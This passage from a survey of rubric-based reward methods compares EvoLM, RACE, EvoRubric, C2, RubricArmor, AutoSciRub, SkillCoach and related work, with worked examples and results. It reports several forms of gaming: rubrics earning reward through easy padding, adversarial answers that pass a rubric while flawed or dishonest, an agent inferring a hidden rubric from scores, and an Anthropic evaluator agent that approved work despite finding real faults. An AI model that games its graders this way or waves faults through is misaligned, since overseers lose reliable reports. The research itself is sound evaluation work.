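He and colleagues found that early advantage collapse explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs on mathematics. EvoLM should be less affected, because it discards groups with identical scores and samples more prompts until it has 64 whose answers get differing scores. This takes about 88 prompts per step at a collapse rate of 27%, and about 114 at 44%. If the rerun kept this feature, the main effect of collapse was extra computation.

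Temporal contrast labels an answer from the current step as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. If the generator hardly improves over 500 steps, as the flat scores suggest, the current answer is hardly better than the earlier one. Late in training, the criteria writer may therefore be learning to detect changes in style more than changes in quality. This is an inference from five benchmarks, and the generator may have improved in ways they don't measure.

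### How RACE sorts the groups

The same paper introduces RACE, which keeps EvoLM's shared model and small frozen judge but changes when each job trains and on what. Identical scores can mean that the rubric misses real differences or that the answers are all alike, and EvoLM treats both cases the same. RACE checks each group of eight answers:

- If the scores differ enough, the group trains the generator.
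- If the scores hardly differ and the answers are nearly the same in wording and meaning, RACE ignores the group.
- If the scores hardly differ but the answers do, RACE blames the rubric. It keeps the group out of the generator's training and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the criteria writer.

(The paper's printed formula selects the lowest-scoring answer twice, but the algorithm in its appendix selects the highest and the lowest.)

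RACE compares wording by counting how many three-word sequences are distinct, and compares meaning by measuring the distance between the answers in a language model's internal representation. Neither measure shows whether the differences matter. Eight solutions to the rectangle problem may use different words and all correctly reach 144. They should get the same score, but RACE would treat the tie as a failure of the rubric and train the criteria writer to separate them. In 95.5% of the groups with identical scores under RACE, every answer scored 0.8 or above. Some of these groups must contain answers that differ in quality, but others are probably just groups of good answers.

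RACE also replaces the fixed 50-step phases with triggers. It switches to training the criteria writer when about 40% of groups have high scores with little spread, using a running average to smooth out brief changes. It switches back when the average reward for rubrics over five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average for the previous five. The thresholds adjust during training to aim for phases of 25 steps for the generator and 12 for the criteria writer. The generator's phases shortened from an average of 27.0 steps in the first half of the run to 21.4 in the second, as its scores reached the ceiling sooner.

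### A reward that keeps the old ranking

RACE doesn't use temporal contrast. The better answer in a saved pair is the one the old rubric scored higher, and a new rubric earns:

reward = new gap / max(old gap, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

If the old rubric scored the answers 0.90 and 0.80, a new rubric that scores them 0.05 apart in the same order gets a reward of 0.5. A gap of 0.10 or more gets the maximum of 1, so for this pair the new rubric gets no extra reward for separating the answers more clearly than the old one did. If the new rubric reverses the order, the reward is negative.

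Dividing by the old gap could amplify noise. Suppose the old scores were 0.91 and 0.90, a difference that may be meaningless. A new rubric would get full reward for a gap of only 0.05 in the same direction, and −1 for scoring the other answer 0.05 higher.

However, GRPO already has much the same effect. All the candidate rubrics in a group are applied to the same pair, so RACE divides all their gaps by the same number, and that number cancels out when GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. With an old gap of 0.10, new gaps of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 give rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as they would be without RACE's division. Only the limits on the reward, at −1 and 1, change the result, and about 12% of rewards reach them.

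The noise therefore comes mainly from the choice of pairs. GRPO gives a near-tie as much influence as a clear difference, and RACE is designed to train on groups whose scores hardly differ. If the old scores are exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule determines which answer counts as better, so the label contains no information about quality.

How often this happens is unclear. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports an old gap below 0.025 in 5.23% of the pairs it examined, but 24.5% of the groups in the generator's phases had identical scores, and any of these that entered the pool would have an old gap of zero. The paper doesn't explain the difference. RACE may have discarded most of them for being too similar, or they may not have been in the sample.

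Arbitrary labels should mostly cancel out over many pairs, but a mistake built into the old rubric won't. Suppose seven of eight answers to the fever question give the warning signs and fluids but omit the dose, so each scores 0.67. The eighth covers everything but also recommends aspirin, which the rubric doesn't mention, and scores 1.0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 21 (75%) are tied, which is above RACE's starting limit of 70%. If the wording also varies enough, RACE attributes the ties to the rubric and saves the aspirin answer as the better one.

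Now the criteria writer proposes the right repair, adding 3 points for not recommending aspirin. The aspirin answer scores 6/9 = 0.67 and the safe one 7/9 = 0.78. The gap falls from 0.33 to −0.11, and the repair receives a reward of −0.33. RACE keeps this group out of the generator's training, but it teaches the criteria writer to preserve the error, because its reward favors widening the old rubric's gap even when the old ranking is wrong.

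### RACE's results

After 500 generator updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. RACE used 200 updates to the criteria writer, while EvoLM's fixed schedule used 500. The largest gain was 4.7 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, which accounts for about a third of the total gain across the eight benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, a judge using RACE's rubrics picked the best answer with 49.2% accuracy, compared with 46.0% using EvoLM's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 65.7% and 63.4%.

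The eight benchmarks exclude HumanEval+, where EvoLM had its largest lead, as well as MATH and AlpacaEval. The researchers ran RACE three times but took the other methods' benchmark scores from earlier reports. They reran EvoLM for IFEval, where RACE scored 78.2 and EvoLM 77.6.

Under RACE, the share of groups with identical scores stayed between about 22% and 29%, with no upward trend. This is lower than the rerun's 44%, but the two are not directly comparable because the RACE figures come from groups sampled during training instead of the 100 fixed prompts. The average spread within groups still shrank from 0.073 to 0.064, so the scores were becoming less informative even in groups where they were not identical.

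In the ablations, every simplified version scored between 70.8 and 72.1:

| Version | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 |
| Thresholds fixed at their starting values | 72.1 |
| Criteria writer trained on pairs from any group | 71.4 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 |
| Fixed 50-step phases, groups still sorted | 71.3 |
| Generator trained on all groups | 70.8 |

Sorting the groups while keeping the 50-step phases gave the same average as EvoLM, so sorting alone didn't help. Changing the schedule wasn't enough either, since RACE also fell to 71.4 when the researchers shortened the target phases to 10 and 5 steps. The gain seems to depend on a particular combination of settings, which nobody has yet tested on another family of models.

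## Tests that criteria must pass before they are used

EvoLM and RACE reward a rubric for widening the gap between answers' scores. GRPO needs such gaps, but a rubric can also create one by scoring the worse answer higher. EvoRubric, EvoRubrics (a different system), C2 and RubricArmor, all from 2026, therefore test model-written criteria further before relying on them.

### Separating answers and being right

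Suppose the generator writes four answers to the fever question. All four recommend fluids. Answers 1 and 3 add that aspirin will do if the paracetamol runs out, while answers 2 and 4 mention no other medicine. The criteria writer proposes three criteria:

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Recommends fluids | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
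| B: Names a substitute for paracetamol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: Recommends nothing unsafe for a child | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A test of spread drops A and keeps B and C, which both have the largest spread possible for a yes-or-no criterion. But B and C disagree about every answer. GRPO gives the aspirin answers an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1 under B alone, and the reverse under C alone. With both in the rubric at equal weight, all four answers tie and the training signal disappears. Telling which criterion is right requires knowing that aspirin can harm children.

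Shan and Shao define discriminative power more strictly, as how well a rubric distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and suggest measuring it on held-out preference pairs. This measure would favor C over B, but it requires labelled pairs.

Dropping criterion A is also risky, because the generator could later stop recommending fluids without penalty. In *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft system that repairs rubrics for spreadsheet tasks, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a criterion that every answer meets may still be a necessary safety requirement. They treat a constant score as a reason to re-examine a criterion, not as proof that it is useless.

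### EvoRubric: validity, variance and consensus

In *EvoRubric*, one model writes eight answers to a prompt, then reads them and writes four separate rubrics. A base rubric from before training stays in force throughout, so the new criteria only add to it. They go through three tests:

1. **Validity.** A frozen copy of the initial model rejects criteria that are false, impossible to check, redundant or trivial, or that reward length or formatting for its own sake.
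2. **Variance.** A separate judge applies the remaining criteria to all eight answers. A rubric earns more if more of its criteria separate them.
3. **Consensus.** The system correlates each rubric's scores for the answers with the average scores from the other rubrics, and rewards agreement.

Rubrics that pass help score the current answers. The system also adds the criteria from the rubric with the highest agreement to a store of up to ten, which it uses when the prompt comes up again.

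Suppose three of the four rubrics score the answers as B does (1, 0, 1, 0) and one scores them as C does (0, 1, 0, 1). Each of the three has a correlation of +1 with the average of the other rubrics (0.67, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33), while the fourth has a correlation of −1. Under its consensus test, EvoRubric ignores any rubric with a correlation of 0.2 or less, so it discards the only rubric that penalizes aspirin. If the rubrics had split two against two, every correlation would have been −1 and EvoRubric would have used none of them.

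The paper itself acknowledges that consensus "does not establish correctness". Four rubrics from one model are also worth much less than four independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and found that they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

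effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With the same correlation of 0.21, four judges would count as about 2.5 independent judges, and with a correlation of 0.6, as 1.4. The correlation between EvoRubric's four rubrics is probably well above 0.21, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture.

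EvoRubric still improved the generator. Across five medical, writing and science benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3, compared with 52.9 for training on fixed rubrics and 53.2 when a separate, untrained model of the same size wrote the new criteria. These are averages over three runs, with a judge from a different model family than the one used in training. The ablations cover the two medical benchmarks:

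| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Full EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| No validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| No consensus | 40.8 | 50.2 |

Without the validity check, the trained model did worse on LLMEval-Med than it had before training. Three annotators experienced with medical rubrics examined the criteria stored for 20 prompts at the end of training. They judged 39.1% of the criteria invalid when training omitted the check and 5.1% when training included it.

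Removing the check lowered the HealthBench score by only two points, even though nearly two in five of the stored criteria were bad. The base rubric may have limited the damage. Because the drop was so small, a good HealthBench score is weak evidence that the training criteria were sound. In blind comparisons on 50 medical prompts, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answers in 42% of cases and those of the model trained with the separate criteria writer in 28%. EvoRubric's clearest advantages were in conciseness and relevance. On factual correctness, it won 40% of comparisons and lost 38%.

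The checker may also become less reliable as training goes on, because it is a snapshot from before training and does not improve, while the criteria writer keeps learning what will pass. The share of invalid criteria in the store rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the training data to 5.1% after the fourth, though some of this rise may come from bad criteria accumulating. Half of the invalid criteria at the end were factual errors, which are the hardest kind to catch for a checker that has the same gaps in knowledge as the criteria writer.

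The annotators agreed with only 78.5% of the checker's verdicts. Since few invalid criteria remained in the store, many of the disagreements may have been over good criteria that the checker rejected.

### EvoRubrics: comparison with prepared rubrics

*EvoRubrics*, from Peking University, trains the generator and the criteria writer as two small add-ons to one base model. At each step they produce four answers and four rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. The criteria writer sees only the question. Its reward has four equal parts:

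- how widely the rubric spreads the scores of the four answers;
- how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning;
- how similar a judge finds it to a rubric prepared beforehand, in this case the physicians' criteria from HealthBench;
- how much the generator's answers improve under the prepared rubric after the generator revises them with the help of the new one.

To test what the prepared rubrics contributed, the researchers trained a version without them. They kept the rewards for spread and diversity, and used the new rubric itself to measure improvement after revision. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. RaR-Medicine is another set of medical questions, MT-Bench tests conversation, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows instructions with several constraints.

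| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, second turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| Prepared rubrics alone | 27.8 | 42.2 | 4.0 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without prepared rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 4.8 | 34.5 |

Without the prepared rubrics, the generator did nearly as well on HealthBench, the source of its training questions, but scored below the untrained model on the other three tests. This may be because a rubric can earn the revision reward by requiring anything that is easy to add, such as a closing summary.

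The prepared rubrics can't account for all of the full system's broader gains, because training on them alone led to almost the same decline. The combination seems to matter, though the researchers ran each experiment only once. Versions that left out one or more of the four rewards scored between 29.1 and 34.5 on HealthBench. Even an untrained criteria writer produced better results than the physicians' rubrics, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the tests.

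The prepared rubrics also reintroduce the limits of fixed criteria. Suppose the prepared fever rubric doesn't mention aspirin. Adding criterion C would then make a new rubric less similar to the prepared rubric, and an answer that drops the aspirin would score no higher under the prepared one. Only the rewards for spread and diversity could favor C, and they could favor B just as much.

A rubric can also cover the right topics but reward the wrong behavior. In one published example, the question asks about emergency signs of throat swelling. The rubric deducts 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh sound caused by a narrowed airway. Its positive weights add up to 32, so the emergency instructions lower the score by 6/32, or about 0.19. The diversity reward compares only the wording of the criteria, so it can't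 detect a weight with the wrong sign.

In another example, on diets for children with ADHD, the first ten weights match, in order, those in the sample rubric that the criteria writer receives with its instructions. The writer apparently copied them instead of choosing weights for the question.

### C2: a judge that can set a rubric aside

Kawabata and Sugawara leave the decision to the judge. In C2, the judge reads a rubric, labels it helpful or misleading, and compares the two answers. If it has labelled the rubric misleading, it discards that verdict and compares the answers again without the rubric. (DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model also filters, but only after the judge has finished its evaluation.)

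The labels for training come from preference pairs. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each one changes the model's own verdict:

margin = log P(picks the better answer) − log P(picks the worse answer)

Suppose the model picks the better answer with probability 0.6 without a rubric, which gives a margin of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A rubric about safety for children raises the probability to 0.8 and the margin to 1.39, so it counts as helpful. A rubric about complete instructions lowers the probability to 0.3 and the margin to −0.85, so it counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers the probability to 0.55 counts as neither, because it reduces the margin but the verdict is still correct.

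The researchers keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric from each pair. They train the criteria writer to prefer the helpful one and reward the judge for both the right verdict and the right label.

A Qwen3-8B judge trained with C2 averaged 78.5% accuracy across four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained only to compare answers. Giving the second judge rubrics from the untrained base model raised its accuracy to only 75.6%. Rubrics from a model four times the size raised it to 78.4%, about the same as C2.

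The weaker Tulu3-8B scored 55.0% without rubrics, 58.3% with C2 and 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics. C2 seems to help a judge use knowledge already in the base model, but it can't supply the knowledge that a larger model would add.

The clearest test of how well the judge rejects bad rubrics used 300 pairs that each had both good and bad rubrics. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%.

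In the ablation, replacing C2's judge with the ordinary one lowered the average on three benchmarks from 83.5% to 81.2%. This drop slightly overstates the value of the test, because the ordinary judge also had no training in using rubrics. Leaving misleading rubrics out of training lowered the average further, to 80.7%.

As with DeepSeek-GRM, only the verdict has to be right, so a rubric that rewards length can still count as helpful.

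The judge may also reject a good rubric because it contradicts something the judge treats as true. When 90% of the rubrics were good, the Tulu judge with C2 scored 51%, compared with 53% for the ordinary judge. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that weaker models reject useful rubrics. A judge that treats aspirin as safe for children might label criterion C misleading, then compare the answers again with the same mistaken assumption.

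### RubricArmor: attacks before training

Checking the criteria on a list doesn't reveal which ones are missing. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers and scored the original and altered versions with HealthBench's rubrics. The rubrics favored the original answer in most pairs for only 3 of 13 types of error. Adding criteria didn't help unless they specified the fact altered by the error.

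Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps by attacking the rubric before training starts. Each round of their method, RubricArmor, goes as follows:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but still fail the task, and describes the flaw.
2. A grader checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
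4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other criteria are intact.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion for the false claim. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

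Across nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement seems to come from better criteria rather than more of them.

When the attacker only described possible flaws without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. On one set of subtle comparisons, accuracy dropped to 69.1%, from 74.7% with the original rubrics, perhaps because repairs for unconfirmed flaws penalized good answers. When the attacker wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw, and no quality judge checked them, accuracy was 72.8%. That version removes two parts of the method at once, so it doesn't show how much the quality judge contributes.

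Yang and colleagues also trained generators with the repaired rubrics on ordinary user questions, then tested them on HealthBench's hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training with the original rubrics and 32.2 after training with the repaired ones. The best rival method scored 30.8. This is better evidence than the preference tests, because the physicians' criteria were not used to write the rubrics or train the generator. But on medical accuracy alone, RubricArmor scored 23.8, below the same rival's 24.8.

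The repaired rubric stays fixed once training begins, so any trick the attacker missed remains available for the whole run. The same language model also serves as attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer, so an error it makes consistently can survive every step.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) document a mistake of this kind in *ImpossibleRubrics*. They had 11 models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer, then had an attacker write a dishonest answer to each question. Depending on which model wrote the rubrics, the dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 questions.

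One question required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no trials of prevention. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of evidence proved that the drug had no effect. The dishonest answer scored 100 and the honest one 36. A quality judge that reasoned the same way would not flag the rubric for repair.

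The measured success rate also depends heavily on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues changed only the setup of this final check, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores. The three setups they tried gave success rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

Using models from different developers can help, since they are less likely to share a mistake. Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired rubrics by comparing spreadsheets from three models, two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. AI reviewers examined 19 repairs to rubrics that had passed a check based on a single model's attempt. They judged that 11 were improvements, 4 were neutral and 4 were harmful. In one kind of harmful repair, the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

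## Agents that write the acceptance criteria before the work

The systems described so far mostly use criteria to train a generator, but a trained model can also write criteria for a single job. Given a vague assignment, an agent (a model that can run code and search for information) lists what the finished work must contain and then does the work. A judge compares the result with the list. The model's weights don't change, so a bad criterion harms one piece of work rather than a whole model. But a new assignment comes without labels or expert answers, so the agent's understanding of the task limits the quality of the list.

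### From a vague assignment to a checklist

AutoSciRub, which *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* introduced in August 2026, writes such lists for scientific research:

1. It splits the assignment into small scientific goals.
2. It grounds the goals in relevant literature and in the data supplied with the task.
3. It turns them into specific criteria that a judge can verify.
4. The agent does the research with the criteria in view.
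5. A judge goes through the criteria one by one, and the agent revises its report and supporting files wherever it has missed one.

Suppose the assignment is "See what these data show about treating fever in children", and the data come from a trial of paracetamol and ibuprofen. One goal is to find out which medicine lowers the temperature more. If earlier trials compared temperatures after four hours, and the data include readings at that time, a criterion could be "Reports the average difference at four hours, with a 95% confidence interval".

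Model-written lists of criteria tend to name the right topics but leave out what a correct answer would say about them. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which presents a system that writes rubrics for financial research, compared such lists with experts' lists. Rival methods covered the topics of 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria. FinAutoRubric covered the topic and stated the expected value for 41% to 81% of them, more than any rival. One rival, Qworld, covered more topics than FinAutoRubric on every benchmark, yet its rankings of the answers agreed least with the experts' rankings. A research agent can't state the result in advance because its task is to find it, so its criteria have to specify methods and evidence instead.

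### Results on two benchmarks

For *ResearchClawBench* (2026), experts turned 40 published papers from ten fields into research tasks. The agent receives the question, raw data and related literature, but not the paper. A judge scores the agent's report from 0 to 100 using an expert rubric based on the paper, and a score of 50 means the report matches the paper.

AutoSciRub raised scores by an average of 2.08 points across three models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and by an average of 2.95 points across three agent programs running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every configuration improved, but the gains are small on this scale. In the benchmark's own tests, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 18.4 and the best agent, Claude Code, scored 21.5. A gain of 2.08 points from 18.4 closes about 7% of the gap to matching the paper.

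The gain was much larger on 20 randomly chosen tasks from AstaBench, a set of tests for research agents by Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025). The average gain across three agent programs was 16.8 points. Each task requires a complete study in AI or language processing. A judge checks each item of a human-reviewed rubric against the report, code and output files together, and the score is the average share of items met. On a 12-item rubric, a gain of 16.8 points means meeting about two more items.

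An agent can meet more items without finishing more tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, report that their agent met 82% of the required items on the hard version of these tasks but completed only 4 of 40 tasks in full. If an agent met each of 12 items independently with a probability of 0.82, it would complete about 9% of tasks (0.82¹²), compared with about 1% at a probability of 0.70. With AutoSciRub, the number of completed tasks stayed the same or rose.

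The two scales aren't comparable, but the kind of assignment probably explains part of the difference. AstaBench's hard tasks name the hypothesis, the comparison groups, the metrics and the statistical tests, so a list drawn from the assignment will overlap with the rubric. The list mainly keeps the agent from skipping steps, and skipped steps, such as repeated runs and specified metrics, were among the main gaps in Qiushi Engine's work.

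On ResearchClawBench, most failures came from the wrong experimental method, evidence that didn't match the paper's, or a missing central finding. In one quantum computing task, the best-scoring agent found the main trend but omitted several further analyses and a model of the errors, and scored 27.45. A checklist helps prevent such omissions only if its writer knows the field well enough to list the missing items.

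The agent sees neither benchmark's rubric, so the gains are evidence that its lists cover some of what experts want. However, checking and revising also give the agent another attempt, which may explain some of the improvement regardless of what the lists contain.

### Criteria for how the agent works

You can't tell from a good report whether the agent that wrote it followed a sound procedure. Many agents have a library of skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for recurring jobs such as checking a document for compliance. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) write criteria for how an agent uses these skills. The criteria cover whether the agent picks the right skills, follows their key steps, combines them in the right order and checks its work before submitting it.

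SkillCoach drafts a rubric for each task, then revises it after the agent's early runs and before the later ones. To make choosing a skill harder, the agent's skill library also contains two unrelated skills and three that look suitable but aren't. A judge credits a step only if the record contains evidence of it, such as the agent opening a file or running a script. Another model reads some of the runs and proposes a small change to the rubric, such as a stricter evidence requirement or a note that a step is optional. SkillCoach tests the change on other runs and accepts it only if it improves the rubric without introducing problems such as credit for steps the agent merely claims to have done.

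Zhu and colleagues measured the quality of the rubrics on 50 test cases from kinds of task that SkillCoach hadn't trained on. Human annotators prepared a reference for each case with the right skills, key steps, order and checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the first and revised rubrics with the reference.

| Measure | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' key points covered (%) | 71.56 | 83.70 |
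| Usability for a judge (0–100) | 81.53 | 94.33 |
| Requirements with no basis in the task (%) | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Same decision as the annotators on whether to accept a run (%) | 82.00 | 96.00 |

They told Gemini to ignore whether the runs had passed the task's automatic test (the validator). An agent can choose the wrong skill and still pass by trial and error, so a rubric scored on predicting success would score higher if it approved such runs. In their tests of agents, when the library included the unsuitable skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for choosing skills fell from 98 to 78, while its task success fell only from 72% to 70%.

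The separation is incomplete, though. SkillCoach uses information about the validator when it drafts the first rubric, and it accepts a change based partly on whether the rubric's verdicts are consistent with the validator's.

Zhu and colleagues also used the rubrics to choose runs for smaller models to imitate:

| Runs chosen for training | Success, 4B model (%) | Success, 9B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
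| No training | 8 | 14 |
| Passed the validator | 6 | 18 |
| Passed, and scored at least 0.95 on the first rubric | 16 | 28 |
| Passed, and scored at least 0.95 on the revised rubric | 24 | 32 |

Most of the benefit comes from having criteria for the process at all. The success rates differ by multiples of two percentage points, which suggests 50 test cases. If so, revising the rubric added four successes for the smaller model and two for the larger one.

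### Agreeing on what counts as done

In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes agents that agree on acceptance criteria before writing any code. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, and a generator builds the program one feature at a time. Before each feature, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. Once the feature is ready, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would, scores the work, and fails it if any score falls below a threshold.

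The agreements were detailed. The one for the level editor in a video game-making program had 27 criteria. But both agents ran on the same Claude model, so they could easily overlook the same criterion. Agreeing on criteria also didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. The engineer had to rewrite the evaluator's instructions several times.

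A single agent given the same request produced a game maker whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. This single comparison doesn't show how much the agreements contributed, because the full system also had a planner and an evaluator. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the agreements for each feature and had the evaluator check the finished program. The evaluator still found that a music program didn't let users drag clips along the timeline, a feature the specification required.

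### What an early list prevents and what it misses

An agent that writes its criteria before the work can't fit them to the result. Suppose the fever trial finds no difference between the medicines at four hours but a clear one at one hour. An agent that wrote its criteria afterwards could make one hour the standard and report a success. If it had chosen four hours beforehand, it would have to report no difference or openly justify changing the criterion.

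Acceptance criteria written before the work miss problems that only the work reveals. The data might show that one clinic's thermometers read a degree too high, which nobody would think to check for before opening the file. In Anthropic's game maker, the engineer got stuck in a level with a wall too high to jump over. The criterion "the player can clear every obstacle" is easier to think of after seeing that failure.

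Some qualities are also hard to list as criteria, whether before or after the work. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, compared its rubrics with experts' judgments. The rubrics agreed with the experts on all 41 judgments of whether the work had followed the direction a scientist set. On scientific quality, the rubrics covered 89% of the experts' judgments and agreed with them 69% of the time. One expert complained that the papers didn't guide the reader through the findings, and no rubric item captured that problem well.

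An agent could keep the criteria it wrote before the work and list later ones separately, much as OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu add criteria during training. The original list would still guard against changing the goal partway through, and readers could see which criteria the agent wrote after it knew the result.

### Lists the agent can see

AutoSciRub shows the agent the criteria to guide its work. The agent may then simply work to the list, adding a confidence interval because a criterion requires one, without checking whether the data support it. The wording of the criteria can also affect the result. An engineer at Anthropic gave both the generator and the evaluator criteria for web design, with phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", and the designs started to look alike. But the criteria also made the first designs better than ones made without any instructions, even before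 the evaluator had given feedback.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a generator writes research plans, and only the judge sees the rubric for each one. Checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing a good plan without it, so even the untrained model can give useful scores. If the generator also saw the rubric, it could satisfy many items by restating them.

A hidden list doesn't stay secret if the agent can see enough scores. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, measured how much of a judge's taste an agent can learn from scores alone. The agent writes instructions for composing poems, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, follows them. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the poems under a rubric that the agent never sees. The researchers wrote five such rubrics, modeled on the styles of different poets. Each score uses up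 part of a fixed budget, and at the end the judge scores poems on new topics written with the agent's final instructions. The result is:

normalized score = (final score − score with no guidance) / (score with the rubric in view − score with no guidance)

If poems average 3 with no guidance and 7 with the rubric in view, a final average of 6 means the agent has closed (6 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 75% of the gap.

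In one run, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of 1,000 scores to learn a rubric based on Milton, the hardest of the five. It first compared broad styles and found that high Romantic verse scored 4.1 and contemporary free verse 3.0. It then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them to its instructions, and tested which ones mattered. Its first batch of poems averaged 3.3, and its final instructions averaged 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap. It used 478 of its 1,000 scores.

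Girit and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so it isn't typical. GPT-5.5's early instructions, for example, scored slightly worse than no guidance. The rubrics also give partial credit for each feature, so every correct guess raises the score. An agent would learn less from a judge that only passed or failed the whole poem.

Matching the rubric is the only goal in this game, but in most real work the rubric is a proxy for quality. An agent that learns the rubric from scores also learns what the rubric omits, such as aspirin in the original fever rubric. This risk depends on how many scores the agent receives. ResearchClawBench scores only the finished report, so an agent learns nothing about the rubric while it works, but a generator in training receives thousands of scores.

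## How criteria drift in human graders and in models

People and agents that list their criteria before starting work can miss problems that only the work reveals. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine practitioners who were testing a language model's output, and named it criteria drift. The study dates from the time of GPT-4, but the later paper *RubricCraft* cites it as the closest precedent for its own method, which finds criteria by comparing several attempts at a task instead of asking a user for grades.

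### EvalGen and its nine users

EvalGen, the tool in the study, helps a developer build automatic checks for a prompt:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Some are short programs, and others are instructions for a model judge.
3. While these run, the developer grades sample outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
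4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the grades.

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system, on 100 product descriptions. They chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and gave it 16 graded outputs. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both systems wrongly failed 39% of the good ones.

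The nine participants had all built products with language models. Their task was to write checks for a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to name up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also changed how they read the criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted name wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most of the names were. Another participant, who had to rethink the rule about hashtags after seeing that some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

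Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Grading some outputs first didn't solve the problem, since the two participants who did so still refined their criteria later.

The researchers suspect that criteria never fully settle, much as courts keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive. A single short session can't test this or distinguish a changed standard from ordinary inconsistency. Telling those two apart would require people to grade the same outputs again after a break. Consistent grades can also hide a change of mind, as when one participant twice reported marking an output as bad only to match earlier grades.

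### Later studies of human graders

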